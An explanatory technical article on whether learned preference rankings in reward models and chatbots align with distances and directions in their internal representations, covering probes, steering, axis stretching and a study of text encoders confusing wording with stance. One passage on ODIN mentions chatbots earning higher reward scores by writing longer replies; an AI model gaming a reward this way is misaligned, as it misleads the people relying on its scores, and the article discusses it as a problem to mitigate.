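# Do Learned Preference Rankings Mirror Geometric Similarity in a Model's Internal Representations?

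## The question and the terms it needs

Language models represent text as vectors, which are lists of numbers that specify points in a space of several thousand dimensions. Models also rank text and tasks. A reward model, which developers use to train chatbots, scores one reply above another, and a chatbot choosing between two tasks may pick some kinds far more often than others. Researchers study whether a text's position in the space is related to its place in the ranking, and whether any relationship depends on closeness, direction or something more complicated.

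The statements "It should be legal" and "It should be illegal" differ by two letters, but a person who endorses one will reject the other. It makes sense for a search engine to place them close together, because both are relevant to the same query, but a system that groups citizens by opinion has to keep them apart. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) uses a similar pair to distinguish semantic similarity, which depends on topic and wording, from preferential similarity, under which two texts are close if the same person would endorse both. Vectors can represent both relations, since two texts can agree in nearly all their coordinates and differ sharply in a few. Measurement is needed to determine whether a model's vectors do separate such statements, and where.

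### Vectors and distances

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a vector for each token at each of its layers. This vector is the hidden state, or activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describe the computation as a running sum. Each token starts from an input vector. Every layer then adds the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a feed-forward block, which transforms what is already there:

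h(layer n) = h(layer n − 1) + attention output + feed-forward output

The coordinates have no special role in this sum, so a concept can lie along any weighted combination of them, called a direction, and not just along a single coordinate.

An embedding is one vector that represents a whole text. Some embeddings come from dedicated encoders, which are trained to give related texts similar vectors. Others come from the hidden states of an ordinary language model. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025) compares the common methods of averaging the hidden states of all tokens and keeping only the last token's. The last token is a natural choice because these models process text from left to right, so only its hidden state can reflect the whole text. Averaging may dilute a difference that depends on one word, such as "legal" versus "illegal".

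Two measures of closeness are in general use. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points, ‖a − b‖. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths. The vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a cosine of 1 and a Euclidean distance of 9. If all vectors have length one, however, the two measures put any set of neighbours in the same order, because ‖a − b‖² = 2(1 − cos(a, b)), as Bouhsine (2026) shows in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*. For the same reason, *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) calls it a myth that cosine suits high-dimensional data better than Euclidean distance does.

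Neither measure is necessarily meaningful. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that some training methods leave the angles between vectors arbitrary. For example, a recommender might predict how much a user will like a film from the dot product of a user vector and a film vector. Multiplying the first coordinate of every film vector by ten and dividing the first coordinate of every user vector by ten changes the angles between films but leaves all the predictions the same. Two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0 before the change. Afterwards they are at (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98.

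Bouhsine attributes the distortion to training rather than to cosine similarity itself. An encoder that uses unit-length vectors throughout training lacks the freedom that causes the distortion, but scaling vectors to length one afterwards does not undo it. Many text encoders are trained this way, but chatbots generally are not, so a cosine between two of a chatbot's hidden states deserves more suspicion.

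### From comparisons to a ranking

A reward model gives each reply a single number, yet its training data contain no numbers, only pairs of replies to the same prompt and a record of which one people preferred. Developers bridge the gap with the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every item i has a score r(i), and that the chance of preferring i to j depends only on the difference:

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

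Equal scores give a chance of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The loss for one training pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the actual human choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen reply scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so training pushes hardest on the pairs the model ranks wrongly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. Because both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, the loss also does not determine how scores compare across prompts.

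*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) describes a reward model as a chat model with one part replaced. The matrix that turns the last hidden state into next-token predictions is replaced by a single weight vector, the reward head. The score is the dot product of this vector with the final-layer hidden state of the last token.

A chatbot has no such output, so researchers infer its ranking from many repeated choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) label two outcomes A and B (one example outcome is "You receive a pet parrot") and ask the model to reply with only the letter of the one it prefers. They then swap the order and pool the answers, since a model may favour an option because of its position. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also controls for the choice of labels and wording. It labels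 each pair with two random letters, asks the question in several wordings and in both orders, samples repeatedly, and discards any answer that names neither letter. The result is a table of how often each item beat each other item. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of outcomes. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, Mazeika and colleagues query only those likely to be most informative.

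A fitted utility is the number that each item receives when researchers choose the numbers to reproduce this table as closely as possible. The Bradley–Terry formula serves here too, now with the model's choices in place of human ones. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, add a constant to the difference in scores to absorb any bias towards one position. Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model instead. It treats the utility of an item x as a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance s²(x), and draws afresh from the curves at each comparison:

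P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s²(x) + s²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The extra parameter allows for choices involving some items being more erratic than choices involving others. Elo scores, used in chess, are Bradley–Terry scores on another scale. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which ranks AI agents by the quality of their freelance work, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a gap of 200 means odds of about three to one.

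None of these formulas guarantees that a consistent ranking exists. If a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, the fit still returns three numbers, and only their poor match with the observed choices reveals the cycle. Studies also differ in what they count as a choice. Mazeika and colleagues mainly record stated preferences between descriptions, whereas Wang and colleagues have the model start on the task it picks and call the result a revealed preference.

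### Probes and steering

A linear probe is a simple predictor that researchers train on a model's hidden states while the model stays fixed. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) collect a model's pairwise choices among thousands of tasks and fit a utility to each task. They record the hidden state h at the end of each task's prompt, then find the weight vector w and constant b that make w · h + b as close as possible to the utility. If the formula also works for tasks outside the training set, w is a preference direction. Other probes take the difference between two hidden states and predict which item wins. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) points out that a linear probe of this kind still scores each item separately, because w · (h₁ − h₂) equals w · h₁ − w · h₂. It therefore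 cannot represent a cycle of preferences. According to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a probe's success is harder to interpret than it seems. A probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in the data, and one safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

Steering changes the hidden state, which a probe only reads. While the model runs, researchers replace the hidden state h at some layer with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength, and record how the output changes. The direction v may be a probe's weight vector w, or the average hidden state over preferred examples minus the average over unpreferred ones. A large enough push in any direction disturbs the model, so a fair test needs a random direction of the same length for comparison and some measure of side effects. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*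 (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) measures how far each push shifts the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences, and compares directions only at an equal shift. Researchers can also subtract from h its component along w and check whether the behaviour survives.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The simplest way geometry could mirror preference is through distance, with items that lie close together holding similar places in the ranking. In the single-person version, a person most approves of the statements nearest their own. A steady fall in agreement with growing distance would support the claim but not settle it, because people who share an opinion often share a vocabulary, and an embedding that captured only vocabulary would show the same fall. Blair and colleagues therefore compare a person's statement with two rewrites, one that keeps the words and reverses the stance,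 and one that keeps the stance and changes the words. If the reversed statement is regularly nearer to the original, the embedding is tracking wording and the claim fails for that embedding.

A direction can predict preference even where distance does not. Most of what separates two texts, such as topic, length and tone, may have no bearing on which ranks higher. A cake recipe and a geometry proof may lie far apart but have the same position along the preference direction, while "legal" and "illegal" lie close together but differ in position along it. A probe that ranks new items correctly would be evidence for such a direction, especially if the items cover topics absent from its training. If the probe did no better than chance, that would count against a linear direction, but the ranking could still take a curved form in the space.

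A probe can also fail more subtly, by doing no better than one trained on embeddings from a separate text encoder, which reflect only the text's content. Gilg and colleagues distinguish an evaluative representation, such as of an ice cream as good, from a descriptive one, such as of it as cold. If a model happened to choose cold desserts, a direction for coldness would rank desserts quite well. Researchers can tell the two kinds of representation apart by holding the item fixed, changing the model's choices (for instance, with an instruction in the prompt), and checking whether the probe's reading changes too.

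The claim that a model uses a direction when it chooses is causal, so predictive accuracy alone cannot establish it. Barez and colleagues note that a hidden state may contain leftovers of earlier processing that no later layer uses. The direction that best predicts a choice is also not necessarily the best one for changing it. Suppose one coordinate holds an item's value plus some noise, and a second holds only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise. But good and bad items differ on average only in the first coordinate, and a push along the probe's direction also shifts the second, which is unrelated to value. Sadeghi and Becker argue more generally that the direction that best separates two groups corrects for the spread within each group, unlike the line that joins their averages.

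The use claim gains support if raising an option along the direction makes the model choose it more often and lowering it makes the model choose it less often, while a random push of equal size has little effect. It loses support if choices don't change under pushes strong enough to alter other outputs. Both results leave some doubt. Steering can work through pathways the model doesn't normally use, and, as Barez and colleagues also warn, a behaviour that survives the removal of a direction may rest on a second copy of the same information. The experiment is unnecessary for the last step of a reward model, because the score is by construction a position along the reward head. It is still unclear which properties of a reply move its hidden state along that direction.

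### Whose preferences

In this research, "preference" can mean what people would choose or what a model would choose. A reward model's ranking estimates what people would pick, while the utilities fitted to a chatbot's choices describe the chatbot's own behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues warn against conflating the two, which can differ even within a single model. Kirin trains probes on a language model's hidden states to tell which of two replies a person preferred. Success would show that the hidden states contain information about human taste, but it would not show which reply the model itself would pick. Similarly, steering that changes a model's estimate of what a user wants may not change which task the model itself chooses.

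A model's choices depend on the role it is playing. Gilg and colleagues stress that a chatbot acts as a helpful assistant by default, and that a few lines of instruction can turn it into a character with very different choices. A fitted utility therefore describes a model under a particular prompt, and a direction that predicts the assistant's ranking may not predict the character's. Wang and colleagues treat a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which can be measured without settling whether the model is conscious or feels anything.

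## Ranking by direction and ranking by distance

The last step of a reward model is a dot product, so some facts about its ranking follow from algebra alone. If a reply has hidden state h, its score is

r = w · h + b

where w is the reward head and b is a constant. The constant cancels when two replies compete, leaving a gap of

r(A) − r(B) = w · (h_A − h_B)

A dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so

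|r(A) − r(B)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖h_A − h_B‖

Two replies with almost the same hidden state must therefore have almost the same score, though how close the states need to be depends on the length of w. Two hidden states that are 0.1 apart can have a score gap of 2 (an 88% preference under the Bradley–Terry model) only if w has a length of at least 20. Training can produce a w this long because, if some direction ranks every training pair correctly, lengthening w in that direction always lowers the loss.

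Items with equal scores can be any distance apart, because moving at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. For example, take three points in a plane, A = (1, 0), B = (1, 5) and C = (2, 0), with w = (1, 0) and b = 0. Their scores are 1, 1 and 2, so C ranks first and A ties with B, even though A is 5 away from B and only 1 away from C.

Similarity does influence which w a model learns. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out the effect of one training step when only the reward head changes. If people chose a reply with hidden state h⁺ over one with hidden state h⁻, the score of any other reply, with hidden state h, changes by

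Δr = η g × h · (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here η is the step size, and g is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. A reply's score rises if its dot product with the chosen reply is larger than its dot product with the rejected one. Suppose w starts at zero and the only training pair is C preferred to A. The difference C − A is (1, 0), so w becomes a multiple of (1, 0). With η = 1 and g = 0.5, the scores of A and B rise by 0.5 and the score of C rises by 1. B ties with A even though B was not in the training data.

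Razin and colleagues also trained whole reward models to prefer replies that agree with a statement over replies that disagree, then tested them on paraphrases. Models with a reward head ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly. Implicit reward models, which have no reward head and score a reply by how much more probable training has made it, ranked only about 2% correctly. The test was small, with four handwritten replies on each side, and models with a reward head lost some accuracy on paraphrases of more realistic data. The result still fits the bound, because a reward head must give nearly the same score to a paraphrase whose hidden state is nearly the same as the original's.

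### Three rankings of the same points

A linear score has no best point, because moving further along w always raises it. Many preferences do have a best point, such as a moderate length for an answer. The psychologist Clyde Coombs devised a model for such cases, the unfolding model, in which each person has a favourite location and ranks items by their distance from it. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, use its other name, the ideal-point model. If u is the ideal point, the utility of an item x is

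U(x) = −‖x − u‖²

If the ideal point is (2, 0), which is also where C lies, direction, distance and cosine similarity give three different rankings:

| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position along (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | C above A = B |
| Minus squared distance to (2, 0) | −1 | −26 | 0 | C above A above B |
| Cosine with (2, 0) | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | A = C above B |

The direction (1, 0) takes no account of the second coordinate, in which A and B differ. Cosine takes no account of length, which is all that distinguishes A from C. Expanding the square shows how the rules are related:

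U(x) = 2u · x − ‖x‖² − ‖u‖²

The last term is the same for every item, so the ranking depends on 2u · x − ‖x‖². The term 2u · x is a linear score along the direction u, and −‖x‖² penalizes long vectors.

If all items have the same length, the penalty is the same for all of them, so ranking by distance from the ideal point gives the same order as ranking by a direction. This applies to encoders that produce unit-length embeddings.

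The penalty also matters less as the ideal point moves further away. If B moves slightly, to (1.5, 5), it beats A along the direction (1, 0). With the ideal point at (t, 0), A's utility then exceeds B's by 26.25 − t. At t = 2, A still wins easily because B is far off to the side. Once t passes 26.25, B wins, which matches the ranking by direction. People whose ideal point lies far outside the range of the available items behave as if more were always better. Exact ties along this direction are an exception. With B back at (1, 5), A leads by 25 however far away the ideal point is, although that lead becomes negligible compared with C's lead over A, which is 2t − 3, as t grows.

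An ideal point allows more rankings than a direction does. If the items lie on a line, a direction can rank them only from left to right or from right to left. According to *Ranking patterns of the unfolding model and arrangements*, an ideal point on the line can produce m(m − 1)/2 + 1 strict rankings of m items. For five items, that is 11 of the 120 possible orders. An ideal point can rank the middle of three items first, which a direction can never do. A reward model can still favour answers of moderate length, since its earlier layers may compute how close an answer is to the right length and store the result along an axis of the hidden state.

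Blair and colleagues compared ranking by distance with ranking by direction on votes from 11 online deliberation datasets. They kept a text encoder fixed and used the votes on each topic to learn a linear map from its embeddings to 20 dimensions. One version scored a statement by its distance from the participant's own statement in the smaller space. The other used the dot product of the two, which ranks statements along a single direction for each participant. The two rules can disagree because statement vectors can differ in length in the smaller space, even though the original embeddings all have length one. Blair and colleagues suggest that this length may reflect a statement's quality. On real statements the rules were about equally accurate, at 77.6% for distance and 77.9% for the dot product. On rewrites that set wording against opinion, distance was more accurate, at 81.1% to 73.3%.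 However, a language model wrote the rewrites, so this result may be weak evidence of how people judge ordinary statements. Cosine similarity on the full embedding has a further problem, because it reflects wording as well as opinion.

### Stretching the axes

Multiplying every first coordinate by 10 and every second coordinate by 0.1 moves the three points to A = (10, 0), B = (10, 0.5) and C = (20, 0). If we compensate by dividing the first weight by 10 and multiplying the second by 10, w = (1, 0) becomes (0.1, 0) and the scores are still 1, 1 and 2. But A is now 0.5 from B and 10 from C, so its nearest neighbour has switched from C to B. The cosine between A and B has risen from 0.20 to 0.999. A person with an ideal point at A would switch from preferring C to preferring B.

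Many language models allow this kind of change because they end with a normalisation step that multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, just before the output weights. Multiplying one factor by 10 and dividing the output weights for that coordinate by 10 gives a model that behaves identically on every input but has different distances between its final hidden states.

The way a model is trained can determine whether such a stretch is possible. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* compares two common penalties that stop a recommender from fitting its training data too closely. If the penalty applies to the product of the two sets of vectors, every axis can be stretched freely. If it applies to each set separately, the scale is fixed. In an extreme case under the first penalty, one permissible stretch gives every pair of different films a cosine of exactly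 0 without changing any recommendations. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, and found that three permissible stretches gave very different patterns of similarity. The second penalty gives unique cosines, but it is still unknown whether they are the best measure of similarity. The proofs cover only linear models. The researchers expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because their layers are often subject to several penalties at once.

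Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if two language models give identical output scores for every input, an invertible linear map turns one model's final hidden states into the other's. Such a map can rotate, stretch and shear the space, and if the output layer has constants, it can also shift it. A linear probe can be adjusted to give the same readings after any of these changes. For example, if the hidden states change from h to Mh, the probe's weights w are replaced with the inverse transpose of M times w.

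The theorem requires at least as many independent rows of output weights as the hidden state has coordinates. A chatbot usually meets this requirement because it scores tens of thousands of tokens. A reward model has only one row, its reward head. If two reward models give the same scores, their hidden states have to match only in their position along the head.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, classify common measurements by the changes of coordinates that they survive. The table applies their analysis to the quantities used here, with w and b adjusted to compensate for each change:

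| Change to every hidden state | Scores | Cosine between hidden states | Nearest neighbours | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate | same | same | same | same |
| Shift by a constant vector | same | different | same | same |
| Multiply all coordinates by one number | same | same | same | different |
| Stretch axes by different amounts | same | different | different | different |

Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training yields one particular set of hidden states, so their distances are facts about the model that developers actually have. But they add that anyone drawing a wider conclusion from the distances needs to show that they stay stable when the model is retrained from a different random start. They also point out that how freely the internal vectors can change without affecting the model's output depends on where in the model a researcher looks. Inside an attention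 module, the "query" and "key" vectors, whose dot products determine how much one token draws on another, can be stretched in opposite ways without changing the output. That particular change leaves the main hidden states as they were, so it gives no reason to distrust the distances between them.

Stretching also changes a probe's weights in the opposite way to a step from one hidden state to another, although both are called directions. If the weight vector and the step both start as (1, 1), the stretch turns the weights into (0.1, 10) and the step into (10, 0.1), and the cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.02. Using a probe's weights as a steering vector therefore assumes that the model's existing coordinates have a meaningful scale.

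One response is to choose a measure of distance that suits the purpose. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, replaces the ordinary dot product with one that makes a chosen set of feature directions perpendicular. For preferences, the natural choice is to learn the measure from the preferences themselves. Xu and Davenport replace squared distance with

(x − u)ᵀ M (x − u)

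and estimate both the ideal point u and the matrix M from paired comparisons. M can give some features more weight than others, and it can let features interact. Their example is a shoe buyer whose favourite material depends on the price. If the axes stretch, M can change to compensate. In the example with A, B and C, M starts with 1 and 1 on its diagonal and changes to 0.01 and 100, after which the squared distance from A is still 25 for B and 1 for C.

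Xu and Davenport show that what the comparisons leave undetermined has no effect on the ranking. For example, multiplying M by a constant changes neither the order of the items nor the ideal point. If M gives no weight to some direction, the ideal point's position along it cannot be recovered, but that position does not affect the ranking either.

In *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) call it a strong assumption that ordinary distance in a large model's space matches human judgements of similarity. They first learn a transformation of the space and then measure distance, doing this for many people at once. Lee and Kondor help explain why learning the measure matters by showing that simple probes that remain valid under every change of coordinates must be polynomials of limited degree. Linear scores have degree one, and ideal-point utilities with a learned matrix M have degree two. Ordinary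 distance is the special case in which M is the identity matrix, and stretching the axes changes M.

### Why a readable ranking may barely affect distance

Even with the axes fixed, a model's hidden states can contain a perfect ranking that has almost no influence on the distances between them. Suppose that the hidden state has k independent coordinates with the same distribution, and that the score is the first coordinate. For two items picked at random, let D₁, D₂, …, D_k be the squared gaps between them in each coordinate. The squared score gap is D₁, and the squared distance is the sum of all k. If each D has variance V, the covariance between D₁ and the sum is V, because the other gaps are independent of D₁. The variance of the sum is kV. Therefore

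correlation = V / √(V × kV) = 1/√k

With 100 coordinates, the correlation between squared distance and squared score gap is 0.1, so squared distance accounts for 1% of the variation in squared score gap. A linear probe could still recover the ranking without error.

This doesn't conflict with the bound, which is restrictive only at distances that random pairs rarely have. By symmetry, a pair at squared distance D has an expected squared score gap of D/k. If the 100 coordinates are normally distributed with variance 1, squared distances average 200 with a standard deviation of 28. A pair two standard deviations closer than average has a squared distance of about 143 and an expected squared score gap of 1.43 instead of 2. Near neighbours have slightly more similar scores, but the difference is easy to miss in a small sample.

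Coordinates in real models vary by different amounts. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, use a measure called the participation ratio, which gives the effective number of dimensions in a set of vectors. If the variances along the main axes are λ₁, …, λ_k, it is

R = (λ₁ + … + λ_k)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_k²)

R equals k if all the variances are equal, and 1 if a single axis has all the variance. For normally distributed coordinates, the result above generalises to s√R, where s is the share of the total variance along the score's axis. If R is 25, the correlation is again 0.1 when the score has 2% of the variance, and 0.5 when it has 10%.

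The correlation, like distance, depends on scale. If the score's coordinate in the 100-dimensional example becomes ten times as wide, its variance rises a hundredfold and the correlation rises from 0.1 to 0.995, but the ranking stays the same. A weak correlation between distance and preference is therefore poor evidence against a preference direction. A strong correlation may mean that the score's coordinate varies far more than the others, or that other coordinates vary with it. The second possibility is realistic for text, because vocabulary tends to vary with opinion.

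Comparisons between whole models can also miss a difference in preference. Centred kernel alignment, a common measure, checks whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Harvey and colleagues prove that it equals the average agreement between the best linear probes on the two networks, across a wide range of quantities the probes might predict, of which preference is only one. If two models share 99 of 100 equally variable, uncorrelated dimensions and differ only in the one that holds the preference score, the measure is 0.99, even though the score can be read from only one of the models.

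### Perpendicular heads with correlated scores

Some reward models have several heads, for example one for quality and one for length. It is tempting to assume that perpendicular heads give unrelated scores, but the points A, B and C show otherwise. The heads (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular. The first gives scores of 1, 1 and 2 and the second gives 0, 5 and 0, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.5. In general, if Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the covariance between two scores is

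cov(w₁ · h, w₂ · h) = w₁ᵀ Σ w₂

Perpendicular heads are certain to give uncorrelated scores only if the hidden states vary equally in all directions, with no correlation between coordinates. If two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the scores from the heads (1, 0) and (0, 1) also have a correlation of 0.8. The heads (1, 0) and (−0.8, 1) give uncorrelated scores, although the angle between them is about 129 degrees. Removing a trait's direction from a reward head can therefore leave the head's scores correlated with that trait.

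Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are also usually close to perpendicular. In 4,000 dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about 0.016 in magnitude. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that this weakened earlier evidence that language models represent separate concepts along perpendicular directions, because random concepts are nearly perpendicular too.

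*ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with one head for quality and one for length, designed to stop chatbots from getting higher scores by writing more. Training penalises any correlation between the quality score and the length of a reply, and separately penalises the dot product of the two heads' weights. An ordinary reward model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 with length. The correlation penalty alone brought this to −0.04 for the quality head, with no loss of accuracy. Adding the dot-product penalty brought it to 0.008 but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Nearly all of the improvement came with the correlation penalty, although the comparison does not include a model trained with only the dot-product penalty.

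## Similar wording and shared opinion in text embeddings

Developers train most text encoders for search and for matching sentences by meaning, without using information about who would endorse a text. But platforms for public consultation would like to use the resulting embeddings to group participants by opinion, or to estimate how someone would vote on a statement they have not seen. Blair and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether distances between embeddings are good enough for these uses.

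The study used 11 datasets in which people both wrote their own views and judged other texts. Five come from Polis and three from Remesh, online platforms where participants write statements and vote on each other's. The other three are surveys in which people rated AI-written statements from 0 to 6. Most of the topics are political, such as abortion, Brexit and the minimum wage, but one survey is about chatbot personalisation. Together the datasets cover 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements.

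From these judgements the researchers built 1.46 million triplets. Each contains an anchor (a text the participant wrote), one statement the participant rated higher and one they rated lower. An encoder gets the triplet right if the anchor has a higher cosine similarity with the higher-rated statement, so guessing would score 50%. One Polis conversation, in Bowling Green, supplies 1.36 million of the triplets. To stop it from dominating, the researchers average the main results over datasets, but each dataset then counts equally, including four Polis conversations with only 11 to 19 participants each.

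The test also assumes that people agree with what they wrote. Polis records authors as agreeing with their own statements without asking them. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, estimated authors' positions from their votes on earlier statements. It predicted that authors disagreed with 18.5% of the 6,980 statements that had enough data. Although these are predictions rather than recorded votes, some of the Polis anchors probably misrepresent their authors' views.

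### Agreement rises with similarity

For the eight datasets with agree/disagree votes, Blair and colleagues sorted statements into five equal groups by their similarity to the participant's own text. With each of four encoders, approval rose with each step up in similarity, by about 15 to 20 percentage points in total, within a range of roughly 40% to 60%. Embedding distance therefore predicts agreement, but only weakly.

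Shared vocabulary could produce the same rise. To separate it from shared opinion, the researchers suppose that opinion on a topic occupies a few dimensions of the embedding, the preference subspace S. The remaining dimensions, T, hold wording, style and anything else that has no bearing on the vote, which they call nuisance. The encoders produce vectors of length one, so cosine similarity is just a dot product, and a dot product can be added up over S and T separately. For an anchor a, a preferred statement p and a less preferred statement n,

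cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = Δ_S + Δ_T

where Δ_S = a_S · (p_S − n_S) and Δ_T = a_T · (p_T − n_T). Cosine similarity gives the two parts equal weight. If both are usually positive, a high accuracy does not reveal which of them is responsible.

The nuisance part can easily outweigh stance when the two conflict. Suppose a single coordinate records stance, with a value of 0.3 for the anchor and its paraphrase, and −0.3 for a version that reverses the opinion. The rest of each vector then has a squared length of 0.91. If the reversed version matches the anchor in everything but stance, its cosine with the anchor is −0.09 + 0.91 = 0.82. If the paraphrase uses different words, so that its nuisance part has a cosine of 0.7 with the anchor's, its overall cosine with the anchor is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.7 = 0.73. Δ_S is 0.18 and Δ_T is −0.27, so the reversed version ranks first even though the stance coordinate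 is correct for all three texts.

### Setting wording against opinion

Blair and colleagues created such conflicts on purpose. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite participants' texts, once with the stance reversed and once with the wording changed, producing 875 "hard triplets". In one, the original text, called the anchor, says that "it" should be legal and that religion has no place in politics if people want real freedom. The reversed version changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place", and has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the anchor. The paraphrase, which calls for legislation to remain secular, has a cosine similarity of 0.82.

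The table gives the percentage of triplets that each encoder ranked correctly. The two right-hand columns give the results for the same encoders after the extra training described below.

| Encoder | Natural | Hard | Natural, after tuning | Hard, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 48.3 | 68.6 | 80.0 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 26.7 | 63.0 | 78.7 |
| BGE-large | 59.2 | 6.3 | 61.1 | 32.8 |
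| all-mpnet-base | 57.8 | 8.2 | 58.6 | 27.4 |

An encoder with no information about stance or wording would score about 50% on the hard triplets. Three of the four encoders score far lower because they usually place the reversed version closer to the anchor. Blair and colleagues conclude that the apparent preference signal on natural data comes "almost entirely" from nuisance factors that correlate with opinion.

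That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The rewrites make the difference in wording as large as possible, whereas two ordinary statements may each share a few words with the anchor. In the numerical example, stance affects the result in the right direction, but wording affects it more. Failure on hard triplets therefore shows that wording outweighs opinion in an extreme conflict, but not how much opinion contributes to the 58% to 65% on natural data.

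The correct answers are also less certain than those for the natural triplets, because they come from the instructions to GPT-4o rather than from votes. The paraphrase in the example leaves out the demand that "it" be legal. Someone could want secular legislation but oppose legalization, or the reverse.

Other studies have found similar failures with different texts. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that encoders give high similarity to pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school". Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested encoders on finding arguments on a stated side of a claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a recent encoder built from a language model, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but the wrong side. If the arguments were evenly balanced, an encoder that always found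 the topic but ignored the side would have an error rate of about 50%. Deleting the word that specified the side, such as "supporting", changed the query's similarity to wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average. Adding a second model that read the query and each argument together reduced the error rate only to 38.5%.

Newer or larger encoders did not do better on natural votes either. Blair and colleagues compared 25 existing encoders, and sentence-T5-XL had the highest average. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large reached 62.9% and Voyage-4-large 60.5%. One encoder that accepts written instructions scored 53.8% with an instruction to find statements with the same stance and values, and also 53.8% with an instruction to find answers to a web search.

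### Training on the conflicts

If wording misleads the encoder, training it on cases where wording and opinion conflict should help. Blair and colleagues give a mathematical argument for this. In its simplest form, the score keeps the preference part as it is and multiplies the nuisance part by a weight λ. Ordinary cosine similarity has λ = 1, and a score that ignores nuisance has λ = 0. The expected Bradley–Terry loss is

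R(λ) = E[log(1 + e^(−(Δ_S + λΔ_T)))]

Theorem 1 assumes that the average Δ_T among triplets with the same preference parts is never positive, and is negative for some preference parts. In other words, wording does not help on average and sometimes points to the wrong text. Under this assumption, the theorem states that R(λ) < R(1) whenever 0 ≤ λ < 1.

The proof starts with the slope of the loss at λ = 0, which is

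R′(0) = E[−Δ_T / (1 + e^(Δ_S))]

The denominator is positive and depends only on the preference parts. With those parts fixed, Δ_T is zero or negative on average, so the loss has a positive slope at λ = 0. The loss is also convex in λ, so its slope never decreases and the loss keeps rising until λ = 1. In the example above, it rises from 0.61 at λ = 0 to 0.74 at λ = 1.

By the same reasoning, training could push λ too low. Because the slope is already positive at 0, the loss falls further when λ becomes negative, to 0.49 at λ = −1 in the example. A negative weight would reward statements for being worded differently from the anchor, which is no better a guide to opinion than similar wording. The researchers therefore stop training early, after 46 steps on 750 triplets for sentence-T5-XL. The theorem treats the embedding as fixed and changes one weight, while real training changes the encoder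 itself, so the theorem gives a reason to expect an improvement but does not guarantee one.

For training data, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five opinions on each of 2,000 political and social issues, and GPT-4o rewrote a sample of them into hard triplets. None of this material came from the 11 test datasets. As the table shows, tuning raised accuracy by about 19 to 52 percentage points on hard triplets but by only 0.8 to 3.4 points on natural ones. Tuning made sentence-T5-XL more accurate for 52% of the 442 participants in the test groups and less accurate for 31%.

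Results for the smallest groups depend on how accuracy is averaged. In the five-person test group for a conversation about universal basic income, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 61.9% when every triplet counted equally, but rose from 55.0% to 58.0% when every person did.

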